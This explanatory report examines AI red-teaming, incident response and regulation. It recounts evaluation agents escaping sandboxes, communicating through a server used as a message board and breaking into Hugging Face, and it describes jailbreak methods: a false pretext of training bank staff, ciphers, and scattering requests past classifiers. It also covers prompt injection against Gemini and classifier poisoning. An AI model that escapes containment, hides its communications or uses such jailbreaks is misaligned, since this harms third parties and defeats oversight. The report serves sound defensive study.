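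A short program that tried to open a public web page from inside the sandbox would probably have revealed Irregular's mistake, without a skilled red team. OpenAI needed to test its server with a real attack, especially after 5 July, when the company knew that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI's account of the next two days lists repairs but no attempt to break into the rebuilt server.

Anthropic had used its models to look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview, but it admits that its wider security work overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It now asks outside testers to have the model under test examine the sandbox for flaws and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. Ideally they do this inside a second sandbox, because otherwise the exercise could cause the incident it is meant to prevent.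 A failed escape gives only limited reassurance, because the evaluation itself may involve thousands of runs.

Anthropic's other rules for testers deal with the conditions that led models astray:

- Testers should confirm that every task has a solution.
- The prompt should say "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that there is no internet access.
- A monitor should watch each run live, alert a person and end the run if the model leaves its permitted scope.

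The first rule is hard to follow in a benchmark like ExploitGym, because establishing that nobody can exploit a particular vulnerability can take a lot of work. The second should help, because unauthorised behaviour fell sharply in AISI's earlier tests when the instructions ruled out internet use. But instructions can't replace containment, since the agents in ExploitGym spent days looking for ways round an instruction to use only the specified vulnerability. Live monitoring seems the most promising of the three, because evaluators can watch for a break-out without making the model refuse the hacking task they want to measure.

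### Who should have responded?

On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff had the evidence and the opportunity to stop the run. A hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity, so an alarm is easy to dismiss as part of the test. The information was also scattered. One team saw agents using the message board in May and the on-call staff knew about it in June, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know the board existed or understand what the communication meant.

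Both security staff and the person in charge of an evaluation should be able to stop it at once, without first having to prove that something is wrong. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company is also building tools to shut down evaluations quickly, and is adding to its incident plan a procedure for misbehaving models that sets out who may stop a run. It has tightened its research network, begun moving high-risk work into stronger sandboxes, and plans to have its own models attack its research environments continuously. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal model behind most of the attack.

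Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, then resumed them under the new rules. It also built a classifier that blocks an apparent escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Irregular told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it had fixed the problems and was writing new standards for safe testing.

The victims can't be expected to catch these intrusions. Hugging Face did, but the organisations Anthropic contacted in July learned of theirs only because Anthropic had gone back through its records. Anthropic has since widened that search to 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the search found four cases, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner.

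METR wants independent researchers to trace such incidents to their causes in training and judge whether a developer's planned fixes would work. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Its study of the Hugging Face attack did not cover OpenAI's fixes, so it doesn't show whether they would prevent another attack.

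## How should incidents change the next round of red-teaming?

After an incident, a developer knows of one way its system can fail. The next round of red-teaming should test whether the repair worked and look for other failures with the same cause. It should also correct whatever led the testers to miss the flaw.

### One fraud case, step by step

Suppose a chatbot is meant to refuse to write scripts for phone scams. A bank reports that callers posing as its security department have been using scripts from the chatbot to rob its customers. In the logs, the user who got the scripts claimed to train bank staff to recognise fraud, then asked the chatbot to play the scammer in a role-play exercise.

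The red team first has to reproduce the failure. It needs the whole conversation, the same version of the model, the same safeguards and many attempts. It then changes one element at a time to find the cause. In this invented case, the results are:

| Version of the conversation | Usable scripts in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| As logged | 31 |
| Last message only, in a new chat | 3 |
| Without the claim to train bank staff | 2 |
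| Without the role-play | 29 |
| With a tax office in place of the bank | 30 |

Removing the role-play or the bank made almost no difference, but the chatbot nearly always refused when the user didn't claim to train staff. The user had made that claim earlier in the conversation, which is why the last message doesn't work when sent alone. A team that hadn't tested these details separately might have started blocking role-play, which would have done little to fix the problem.

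The team next generates variants that keep the cause of the failure but change everything else. The user might claim to train police officers or shop workers, the scammer might pose as a grandchild, and the conversation might be in Spanish or take twenty messages. An automated attacker can help generate these variants, as GPT-Red does at OpenAI with attacks that people have found. The team gives the engineers some groups of variants and holds back other whole groups for the retest, such as everything in Spanish. If it held back a random fifth instead, almost every held-back variant would closely resemble one the engineers had seen, and the retest would be too easy. The team also writes harmless requests that resemble the attack, such as a real trainer's request for a list of warning signs or a pensioner's question about whether a call she received was a scam.

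The engineers might repair the system by retraining a classifier to judge whether a reply would work as a script on a real victim, whatever reason the user gives. Suppose the original conversation then produces no scripts in 50 runs, but the variants the engineers saw still succeed 2% of the time and the held-back variants 19%. The repair has only partly worked. If the share of harmless requests blocked has also risen from 1% to 6%, the engineers have created a second problem.

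Once the repair is good enough, the team keeps regression tests from every group of variants, along with the harmless requests, and runs them on each later version. It should run each test many times and record how often it fails, because 50 runs without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of about 6%.

Last, the team revises the threat model. The team had assumed a criminal would want a complete script. But later in the logs, the callers typed in what the victim had just said and asked what to say next. Rewording the original request would not have led the team to discover this. Because the callers asked for one sentence at a time, a classifier that looks for scripts might miss these requests. The next round should test live coaching, by voice as well as text, and for other kinds of fraud.

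### How much a defence can learn from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a defence can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing very few examples. They took six known methods, such as writing a request in cipher or steering a conversation gradually towards a forbidden subject, and gave the defence one successful example of each. A language model then made 1,000 attempts per method to write imitations that asked for other harmful things. The researchers used the imitations and a set of harmless requests to retrain a classifier that screens users' messages.

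The retrained classifier cut the success rate of new attacks by the same methods more than 240-fold, averaged over three models. It cut the success rate of variants that were not in its training data more than 15-fold. In the cipher attack, for example, the training examples used a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes, and the variant used Morse code.

Across both kinds of test, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the classifier learned only from the original examples, and about 1.3% of the time when it also learned from the full set of imitations. Another defence, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules, did well against the same methods but lost much more of its advantage on the unseen variants than the classifier did.

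The retrained classifier refused harmless requests hardly more often than before. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably partly because the harmless requests in its training came from the same public collection as those in the test.

The experiment also assumed that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, so it tested the speed of learning, not detection. Peng and colleagues add that the approach suits harms that build up over many small failures. Phone fraud is one example, because a repair within days can protect most later victims. The repair would come too late if a single answer could cause a disaster.

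The unseen variants were also fixed in advance, whereas real attackers can study the new classifier and look for ways round it.

### Attackers who adapt to the repair

Later research on adaptive attackers is much less encouraging. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored their attacks to each of 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Three of the 12 relied on training a model against known attacks. Against one of these three, MetaSecAlign, a standard set of prompt injections succeeded 2% of the time and the new attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

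Four of the 12 defences were filters. Peng and colleagues' classifier was not among them, but most were trained in a broadly similar way, on known attacks and harmless prompts. The most resistant of the four still failed 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and let them see how confident the filters were, which a phone scammer could not see. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, a group that includes many criminals.

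Google had a similar experience with Gemini, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). It trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore prompt injections, then tested it on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and 18% on the new one. The test was held out in the sense that none of the tools in its prompts had appeared in the training. But when Google let automated attackers work on Gemini 2.5 itself, one reached a 94.6% success rate in a scenario involving calendar events, after 2,160 queries. Without that second test, the researchers write, they would have "incorrectly concluded" that the model was more robust than it is.

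The training did reduce attack success, by about 47% on average across the scenarios and methods tested, and adding a warning to the prompt reduced the 94.6% to 6.2%. But even though Google had kept the first test's tools out of the training, the test was misleading because its attacks were designed for the old model. In the fraud case, as well as testing held-back variants, the company should therefore tell a skilled red-teamer exactly how the repair works and give them a few days to beat it.

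A fix should last longer if it removes the cause of the failure. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attackers who got past Anthropic's classifiers by scattering a request through a longer text or by having the model answer in riddles and code words. One classifier read only the prompts and another only the answers, so neither could connect an answer to its prompt. The researchers replaced them with a single classifier that reads both together.

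Red-teamers found 13 serious flaws in 695,000 queries against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. That is about half as many per query, but with so few flaws the difference could be due to chance. If the two systems were equally weak, two or fewer of the 15 flaws would turn up in the new one about a quarter of the time.

After further changes, the final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38% for the first generation, so the developer made it stronger without blocking more harmless requests. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. Nobody had found one during the bounty for an intermediate version either, but experts outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

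Attackers can also target the learning process. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's safeguards use Peng and colleagues' method. It also shows that attackers who get specially written jailbreaks into the training data can make a classifier block harmless requests or miss harmful ones.

### Other ways the loop fails

The quickest way to stop an attack is to block everything that resembles it, which can include harmless requests. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5, for example, flags routine coding more often. Developers can handle wrongly blocked requests through the same process as attacks. When Fable 5's biology classifier was blocking too much, Anthropic rewrote its rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked a range of experts for comments. It then retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests.

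Test prompts can also leak into training, often unintentionally. An engineer might look at the held-back variants that got through, adjust the classifier to catch them and run the same test again. Or another team might find a folder of labelled attacks a year later and train the next model on it. The regression tests then pass whether or not the model would resist new attacks. Wallace and colleagues warn that models quickly overfit to small sets of attacks, learning to resist those but remaining vulnerable to others. OpenAI kept all agentic coding out of GPT-5.6's training against prompt injection so that it could test the model in that field. A company with fewer resources can put someone outside the repair team in charge of the held-back variants and replace any that the engineers have seen.

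Privacy rules may keep red-teamers from seeing the logs of the fraud conversations, which contain victims' names and bank details. Response staff who have access can rewrite a conversation with invented people, then check that the new version produces a script about as often as the original. If the original produces one in 31 of 50 runs and the rewrite in only 6, they have removed something important. If the company has already deleted the logs, the red team has only the bank's description and may never learn that the claim to be training staff was the cause.

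Finally, the company may not share the lesson with others, while the scammers try the same story on another chatbot. Sharing can help even when the details differ. For example, OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to check its own tests.

### Scoring red-teaming by incidents

Suppose a company confirms 20 incidents in a year and compares each with the red team's earlier findings. Thirteen match no finding, four match a finding whose fix failed, and three match a risk that managers accepted at release.

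For the 13 unmatched incidents, the red team's search was at fault. The company should find out why the team missed each one and change the testers, subjects or timing accordingly, since more hours of the same testing would probably find few of them.

In the four cases where the repair failed, the red team had already found the flaw. A bigger team would find more flaws but wouldn't improve the repairs. The company needs harder retests, and should check that each repair reached every version of the product.

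For the three accepted risks, managers should review the release decisions. Accepting a risk is not always a mistake, so they should compare the harm they expected with the harm that occurred. If they expected a few small frauds and three occurred, they may not need to change anything. If the losses were ten times what they expected, they should restrict the feature or add safeguards, and review how they estimate risk.

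The red team had found 7 of the 20 problems beforehand, or 35%. This is not the share of all flaws that the team finds, because it excludes those that engineers properly repaired before they caused incidents. If a team found 200 flaws and engineers permanently repaired all but seven, it would get the same 35% as a team that found only those seven.

The score is also imprecise. With 13 unmatched incidents out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying share is about 43% to 82%, so a fall to 10 the next year could easily be due to chance. Incidents differ in severity too, and one of the 13 may have done more harm than the other 19 combined.

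Someone outside the red team should decide whether an incident matches an earlier finding. Otherwise the team could protect its score by filing vague findings such as "the model may assist fraud", which would match almost any scam. Under a stricter rule, a finding matches only if a proper retest of its fix would have covered the incident.

A low incident count may only mean that the company is bad at detecting incidents. Suppose 100 incidents happen in one year and the company detects 20 of them. The next year, better red-teaming reduces the true number to 60, and better monitoring lets the company detect half of them. The company now counts 30 incidents, 50% more than the year before, even though the true number fell by 40%.

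The true share of unmatched incidents is probably higher than 13 in 20. Companies tend to monitor for harms they have already thought of, so they are more likely to notice an incident that matches an earlier finding.

To estimate how much abuse its monitoring misses, a company can have staff imitate known kinds of abuse on the live service and count how many attempts the monitoring flags. Reviewing a random sample of conversations would also catch kinds of abuse that nobody had thought of, but if only 1 conversation in 100,000 is abusive, a sample of 10,000 will probably contain none. A simpler check is to record who noticed each incident first. If victims, journalists or the police were first to report 15 of 20 incidents, the company's monitoring is probably weak.

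### Bounties, disclosure and shared records

Outsiders can find flaws before those flaws cause an incident. A bounty mostly brings in reports of the kinds of flaws the developer asks for. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to all five of its biology questions from a single prompt. Applicants had to be accepted first, and OpenAI decided whether to reward partial successes. Anthropic has run a bounty on classifiers it had not yet deployed, which gave it time to fix flaws before users depended on the classifiers.

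Other programmes are broader. OpenAI also has a bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities, and its safety and security teams can pass reports to each other. For Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties, and said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

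Researchers also find flaws that no bounty covers. In coordinated disclosure, a practice from computer security, the finder reports a flaw privately and gives the developer time to fix it before publishing. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that AI lagged far behind software security in handling such reports. They proposed that researchers report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules. They also proposed that developers accept reports on a broad range of flaws and offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Their third proposal was a shared system to pass each report to everyone it affects, because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models.

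Progress since then has been uneven. In January 2026 HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI research, as SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reports. CyberScoop notes that it builds on a US Justice Department policy, announced four years earlier, of not seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law. The safe harbour covers only researchers who test the systems of companies that adopt it. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes FLARE-AI, a shared system for reporting flaws and incidents that is so far a working demo.

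*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 44% of the vendors it examined did not mention AI in their vulnerability disclosure policies. Another 39% either dismissed reports about AI or had no way to receive them. Some vendors may have improved since, but *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) still argued that researchers had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a research organisation, so he would benefit from a better system.

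Red teams can use shared incident records to find what their threat models omit. The vendor study found that vendors and researchers both concentrate on technical vulnerabilities, while most of the recorded incidents involve harmful content. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news reports, so they over-represent the incidents journalists notice. News reports rarely include the prompts, the model version or the safeguards in use, so a red team can use these records to decide what to test but usually can't reproduce the failures.

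### Publish or keep secret?

The best argument for publishing attack methods is that secrecy hides weak defences, even though it also protects users. Nasr and colleagues recognised that someone could misuse their methods, but published them because without strong public tests developers would keep deploying defences that only look robust. Publication also lets outsiders check whether a repair worked. Anthropic points out that security professionals have long believed defenders gain more than attackers from responsible disclosure.

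That belief comes from software, where a patch usually closes the hole for everyone who installs it. A jailbreak may have no complete fix, and even if one developer blocks it, the published prompt may still work on a competitor's model or on open-weight models that nobody can recall. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red itself secret, and releasing a tool that finds new attacks on demand seems unlikely to help defenders more than attackers.

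A secret jailbreak may not stay secret for long, since another team can find it independently, as happened with the imitation reasoning notes. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a jailbreak zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. That score makes sense on the day of the report, but it should rise as a second discovery becomes more likely. Otherwise a developer could keep a flaw's rating low, and delay fixing it, by keeping its finder quiet.

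Developers can often share the lesson without the working attack. They can publish the type of flaw, the versions affected, the date of the repair and the attack's success rate before and after it, and give the exact prompts only to other developers and vetted testers. Publication deadlines, which are common in software security, stop a company from delaying forever, though they may need to be longer if several developers have to make repairs. In the fraud case, the company could tell banks and other AI developers at once that scammers pretend to train bank staff and use chatbots for live coaching. The banks could warn their customers that day, and other developers could write their own tests without seeing the original conversation.

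## What do laws require of each activity, and who inside a company decides?

The main rules for large AI developers in the European Union and the United States set firm deadlines for reporting incidents but leave most choices about testing and release to the developer.

### The rules and their dates

*Article 55* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act applies to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes as the most advanced or impactful models. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the duties in detail. A provider can follow the Code or show in some other way that it complies. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them, for example by recalling a model, until 2 August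 2026 (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the law's starting date as 1 January 2026.

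The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shares much of its wording with California's law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. But the reporting section in New York's official code, the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its deadlines do not yet apply in December 2026, though California's do.

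The federal government has no comparable law. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives instructions to government agencies and offers developers a voluntary arrangement. Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft from the same month that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

| Rule | Capability evaluation | Red-teaming | What to report, to whom and how fast | In force in December 2026? |
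|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Required, using state-of-the-art methods | Required, as part of model evaluation | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities, "without undue delay" | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Full risk assessment before release, with a report to the AI Office | One of several suggested evaluation methods; safeguards must resist jailbreaks | Serious incidents, to the same authorities, within 2 to 15 days | Yes, for companies that sign it |
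| California SB 53 | Large developers must follow their own published framework and publish a summary of results by release | Not named, but the framework must cover outside assessment of safeguards | Critical safety incidents, to the Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; imminent danger to life, to a suitable authority, within 24 hours | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Critical safety incidents, to an office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours; imminent danger to life as in California | No |
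| Executive Order 14409 | Classified government tests of cyber capability, with voluntary access to models | Not mentioned | Nothing | Yes |

### Where the rules merge testing and where they separate it

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires model evaluation "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", so red-teaming counts as a kind of evaluation under EU law. The Code of Practice also lists red-teaming as an evaluation method, alongside benchmarks and human uplift studies. A provider that read only these passages might report a single score for red-teaming and capability evaluation.

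Other parts of the Code prevent this. Before release, the provider must send the AI Office a report comparing the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when its capabilities are fully elicited. Safeguards must also withstand jailbreaks and further training meant to undo them. After release, the provider must give some outside evaluators free access to both the version on sale and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. The Code therefore requires most of the evidence needed to distinguish the two activities, even though it merges their names.

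The provider must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples could be enough to show that a grader has been counting a model's refusals as inability to do the task, but they would almost never include something as rare as the break-ins during tests of Claude. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

The testing duties in California's and New York's laws don't mention red-teaming. The laws distinguish the thresholds a developer uses to judge capabilities from the measures it takes to reduce risk, and they require it to describe how outsiders assess both the risks and those measures. Neither law sets a minimum amount of testing, so the amount required depends on what the developer's framework promises. A developer that promises 200 hours of attacks by outside specialists has to deliver them, but a promise of "appropriate testing"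 commits it to very little. New York's law requires a description "in detail", which may limit such vagueness.

Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that spent only a few afternoons red-teaming for such a risk could therefore risk breaking these laws if it advertised "extensive red-teaming."

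The federal order covers only cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The designation indicates what the model can do, not whether the product's safeguards work. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days after the president signed the order, the government used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 off the market.

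### What counts as an incident

Under the Code, a company has to report when its model's involvement, direct or indirect, led to serious harm. The deadline depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights

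The time limit for reporting starts when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. Companies get more time to report a death than a network breach, perhaps because a breach can spread while the company writes its report.

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, as any of four events. The first is tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in injury or death. The second is the developer losing control of the model, again resulting in injury or death. The third is actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of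 certain kinds.

### A jailbreak that has harmed nobody

None of these rules requires an incident report when a researcher finds a jailbreak and tells the developer before anyone has misused it. The Code requires reports of serious harm, and none has occurred. The state laws cover deception by the model, but here a person deceived it.

The Code may still require the provider to tell the AI Office. The provider's pre-release report must state the conditions under which its case for releasing the model would no longer hold, and the provider must update the report if a jailbreak materially undermines that case. A universal jailbreak would probably meet that threshold if the release depended on the model's classifiers, but a narrow one probably wouldn't. The provider has "a reasonable amount of time" to update the report, plus up to five business days to send it. Regulators may therefore learn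 of a single break-in sooner than they learn of a flaw that could help thousands of attackers.

The Code also bars signatories from retaliating against independent evaluators who test responsibly, and signatories normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These protections are for evaluators to whom the provider has granted access, so someone who happens to find a jailbreak in the public app may not have them.

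### An account used for fraud

If a user gets a chatbot to write messages for a phone scam and several victims lose their savings, this is not a critical safety incident under California or New York law. The losses are far below the $1 billion threshold, and theft counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, but here the criminal was directing it.

In the EU, the classification of a purely financial scam depends on how large a loss counts as "serious harm to property", and the Code gives no figure. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* describes draft Commission guidance that is more specific about health, where serious harm includes hospitalisation and serious psychological conditions. A scam that put a victim in hospital would therefore be easier to classify than one that only took money.

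A low threshold would produce many reports. If one in 10,000 of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 had caused a reportable loss, that would have been 1,140 incidents, or about six a day. The Code allows a company to combine similar incidents that occur close together into one report, which would make the number manageable. The harder problem is that the company often doesn't know whether anyone lost money. Signatories have to check police and media reports for incidents, but many victims never find out that the scammer used AI.

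### A model that breaches a third party during a test

The Code covers the break-in at Hugging Face most directly as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report within five days. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in their agents' files on 19 July. That discovery would probably give a signatory reasonable suspicion of a breach, so its report would be due around 24 July.

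A developer could object that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research before they go on the market, which arguably describes the internal model behind most of the attack. The Code's duties, however, cover a model's whole life, including development before release, and signatories agree to interpret them in light of their purpose of reducing systemic risk. That purpose favours reporting, since a victim's losses don't depend on whether the model was for sale. But the Code, unlike the Act's definition, is not binding law.

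In California the same attack might not be reportable. It caused no known injury and far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the clause on deception could apply. The exception for tests might not help the developer, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. But the clause applies only if the agents' use of a software server as a message board was a "deceptive technique" and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and both points are open to dispute. The argument for deception is weak where a misconfiguration left the internet connection open, as in Irregular's tests. This looks like the biggest gap in the state laws, since a model can break into another company's systems without creating any duty to report it.

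The federal order requires no report either. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but does not address developers whose models leave their test environment on their own.

### When the clock starts, and who sees the report

California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72-hour period can start earlier, when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A company therefore can't extend New York's deadline by delaying its formal decision that an incident occurred. Neither law's reporting section specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's. At OpenAI, on-call staff learned of the agents' message board before the leaders responsible for incident response did.

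The first report under the Code covers the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company can leave the root cause for later reports, the last of which is due within 60 days after it resolves the incident. This suits response teams, whose first job is to contain the incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts whether that principle will hold in practice.

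The final report has to include the inputs that led to the failure and any safeguards that someone got past, which a red team needs to reproduce the failure. But other developers will rarely see the report, because the Act requires authorities to treat such information as confidential. California's reporting form covers only the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The state will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year from 2027, and New York will do so from 2028. This information could show which kinds of incident are common, but a red team could hardly build a test from it.

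### Separate teams or a joint one?

The main argument for separate teams is independence. An engineer who built a classifier has a reason to hope that attacks on it fail, and so does that engineer's manager. The work also requires different skills, since someone who can judge a virology protocol may not know how to trace a stolen account. And incident response takes place over minutes and hours, while a good evaluation can take weeks, so if the same people do both, every incident will interrupt the testing.

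The argument for a joint team is that evidence gets lost between separate teams, as it did at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. Investigators have the logs that red-teamers need to reproduce a failure, and testers who know the product can show engineers where to repair it.

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. In several organisations, the same people attacked the system and proposed the repairs. One participant said the team assigned areas to attack each day, then reported "where and how to fix the problems". The researchers attribute this partly to limited resources and pressure for efficiency, so it isn't evidence that combining the roles works best.

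The interviews also suggest that a separate team isn't automatically independent. One outsourced red-teamer said that managers were angry about the results and ordered the team to stop attacking because they wanted the defenders to win. Another participant's team, at a social media company, worked from lists of assigned keywords and did not discuss harms outside them. Testing usually came just before release, too late to influence the design. The sample was small, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, so these accounts may not describe the largest developers. But they do show how managers can control a red team's findings without editing its report, by choosing what it may attack and for how long.

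The Code recommends one way to divide the work. An executive in charge of research or product also manages the risks and the response to serious incidents. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and conducts risk assessments. This second executive must not run research or product development. A board committee oversees both executives, and an internal audit function or its equivalent checks them. This arrangement gives incident response to the people who can repair the model fastest, but it also lets the head of a product decide how serious that product's failure is.

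A developer could reduce that conflict by having the two teams share evidence but keep their judgements separate. Red-teamers would see the incident logs and attend the reviews, and responders would suggest attacks for the next test. But the red team would report to someone outside the product group, who would decide whether a repair had passed.

### Red-teaming as labour

In December 2024 Gillespie and colleagues likened red-teaming to content moderation, the work of reviewing harmful posts for online services. A risk expert whom Ren and colleagues interviewed also described red-teaming as moderation done in advance. People in both jobs may spend their days with violent or sexual material. Unlike a moderator, who judges what others have written, a red-teamer has to think up the harmful request and keep improving it until it works.

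Ren and colleagues found that the work fell disproportionately on marginalised staff. One of the two women in the study said it was slightly uncomfortable when a male colleague presented pornographic test material to the team, and that the room felt much more normal when a woman did it. Two women are too few to show how common this is, but if people avoid a subject because it is unpleasant to look at, or leave after a few months, the company will test less thoroughly for the most disturbing harms. Breaks and counselling, which companies already consider for incident staff, can therefore also improve test results.

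### Who may delay a release or withdraw a model?

None of these rules gives a red team the power to stop a release. The Code allows a signatory to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable under criteria it writes itself. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The signatory has to explain to the AI Office how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it, so an executive who overrules a red team may at least have to defend that in writing.

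California and New York require large developers to describe how they review test results when deciding whether to deploy a model, and to follow that description. In New York, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Even $3 million is at most 0.6% of the annual revenue of any developer subject to the penalty. A large developer also can't operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which covers matters such as ownership and contact details, not test results.

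Published company rules have given executives the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. Someone has to weigh red-team findings against other considerations, and testers who could block any release indefinitely would be under great pressure to find fewer problems. But if testers can only advise, a company can easily ignore a vague warning, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

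A reasonable compromise would be to let the head of the red team delay a release for a limited time, such as a week, to investigate a concern. An executive who wanted to end the delay sooner would have to give reasons in writing. The written record would also show if testers were delaying every release.

Withdrawing a live model is more urgent, and a mistake disrupts customers more. Staff on call should be able to block an account or restrict a feature immediately, but a senior executive reachable at any hour should decide whether to withdraw the whole model. Staff who see that decision going wrong have some protection if they go to the authorities. Goodwin notes that SB 53 extends whistleblower protections, and Samwald and colleagues consider it a sign of a healthy company that it does not retaliate against anyone who reports systemic risks they learned about while working for it. That wording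 would include contractors, who do much of the red-teaming.

Restarting a system should have a stricter rule than stopping it, because the people who want to restart it have often just repaired it. If someone outside the evaluation team had needed to approve OpenAI's restart in July, that person could have asked for a test attack on the rebuilt server first.
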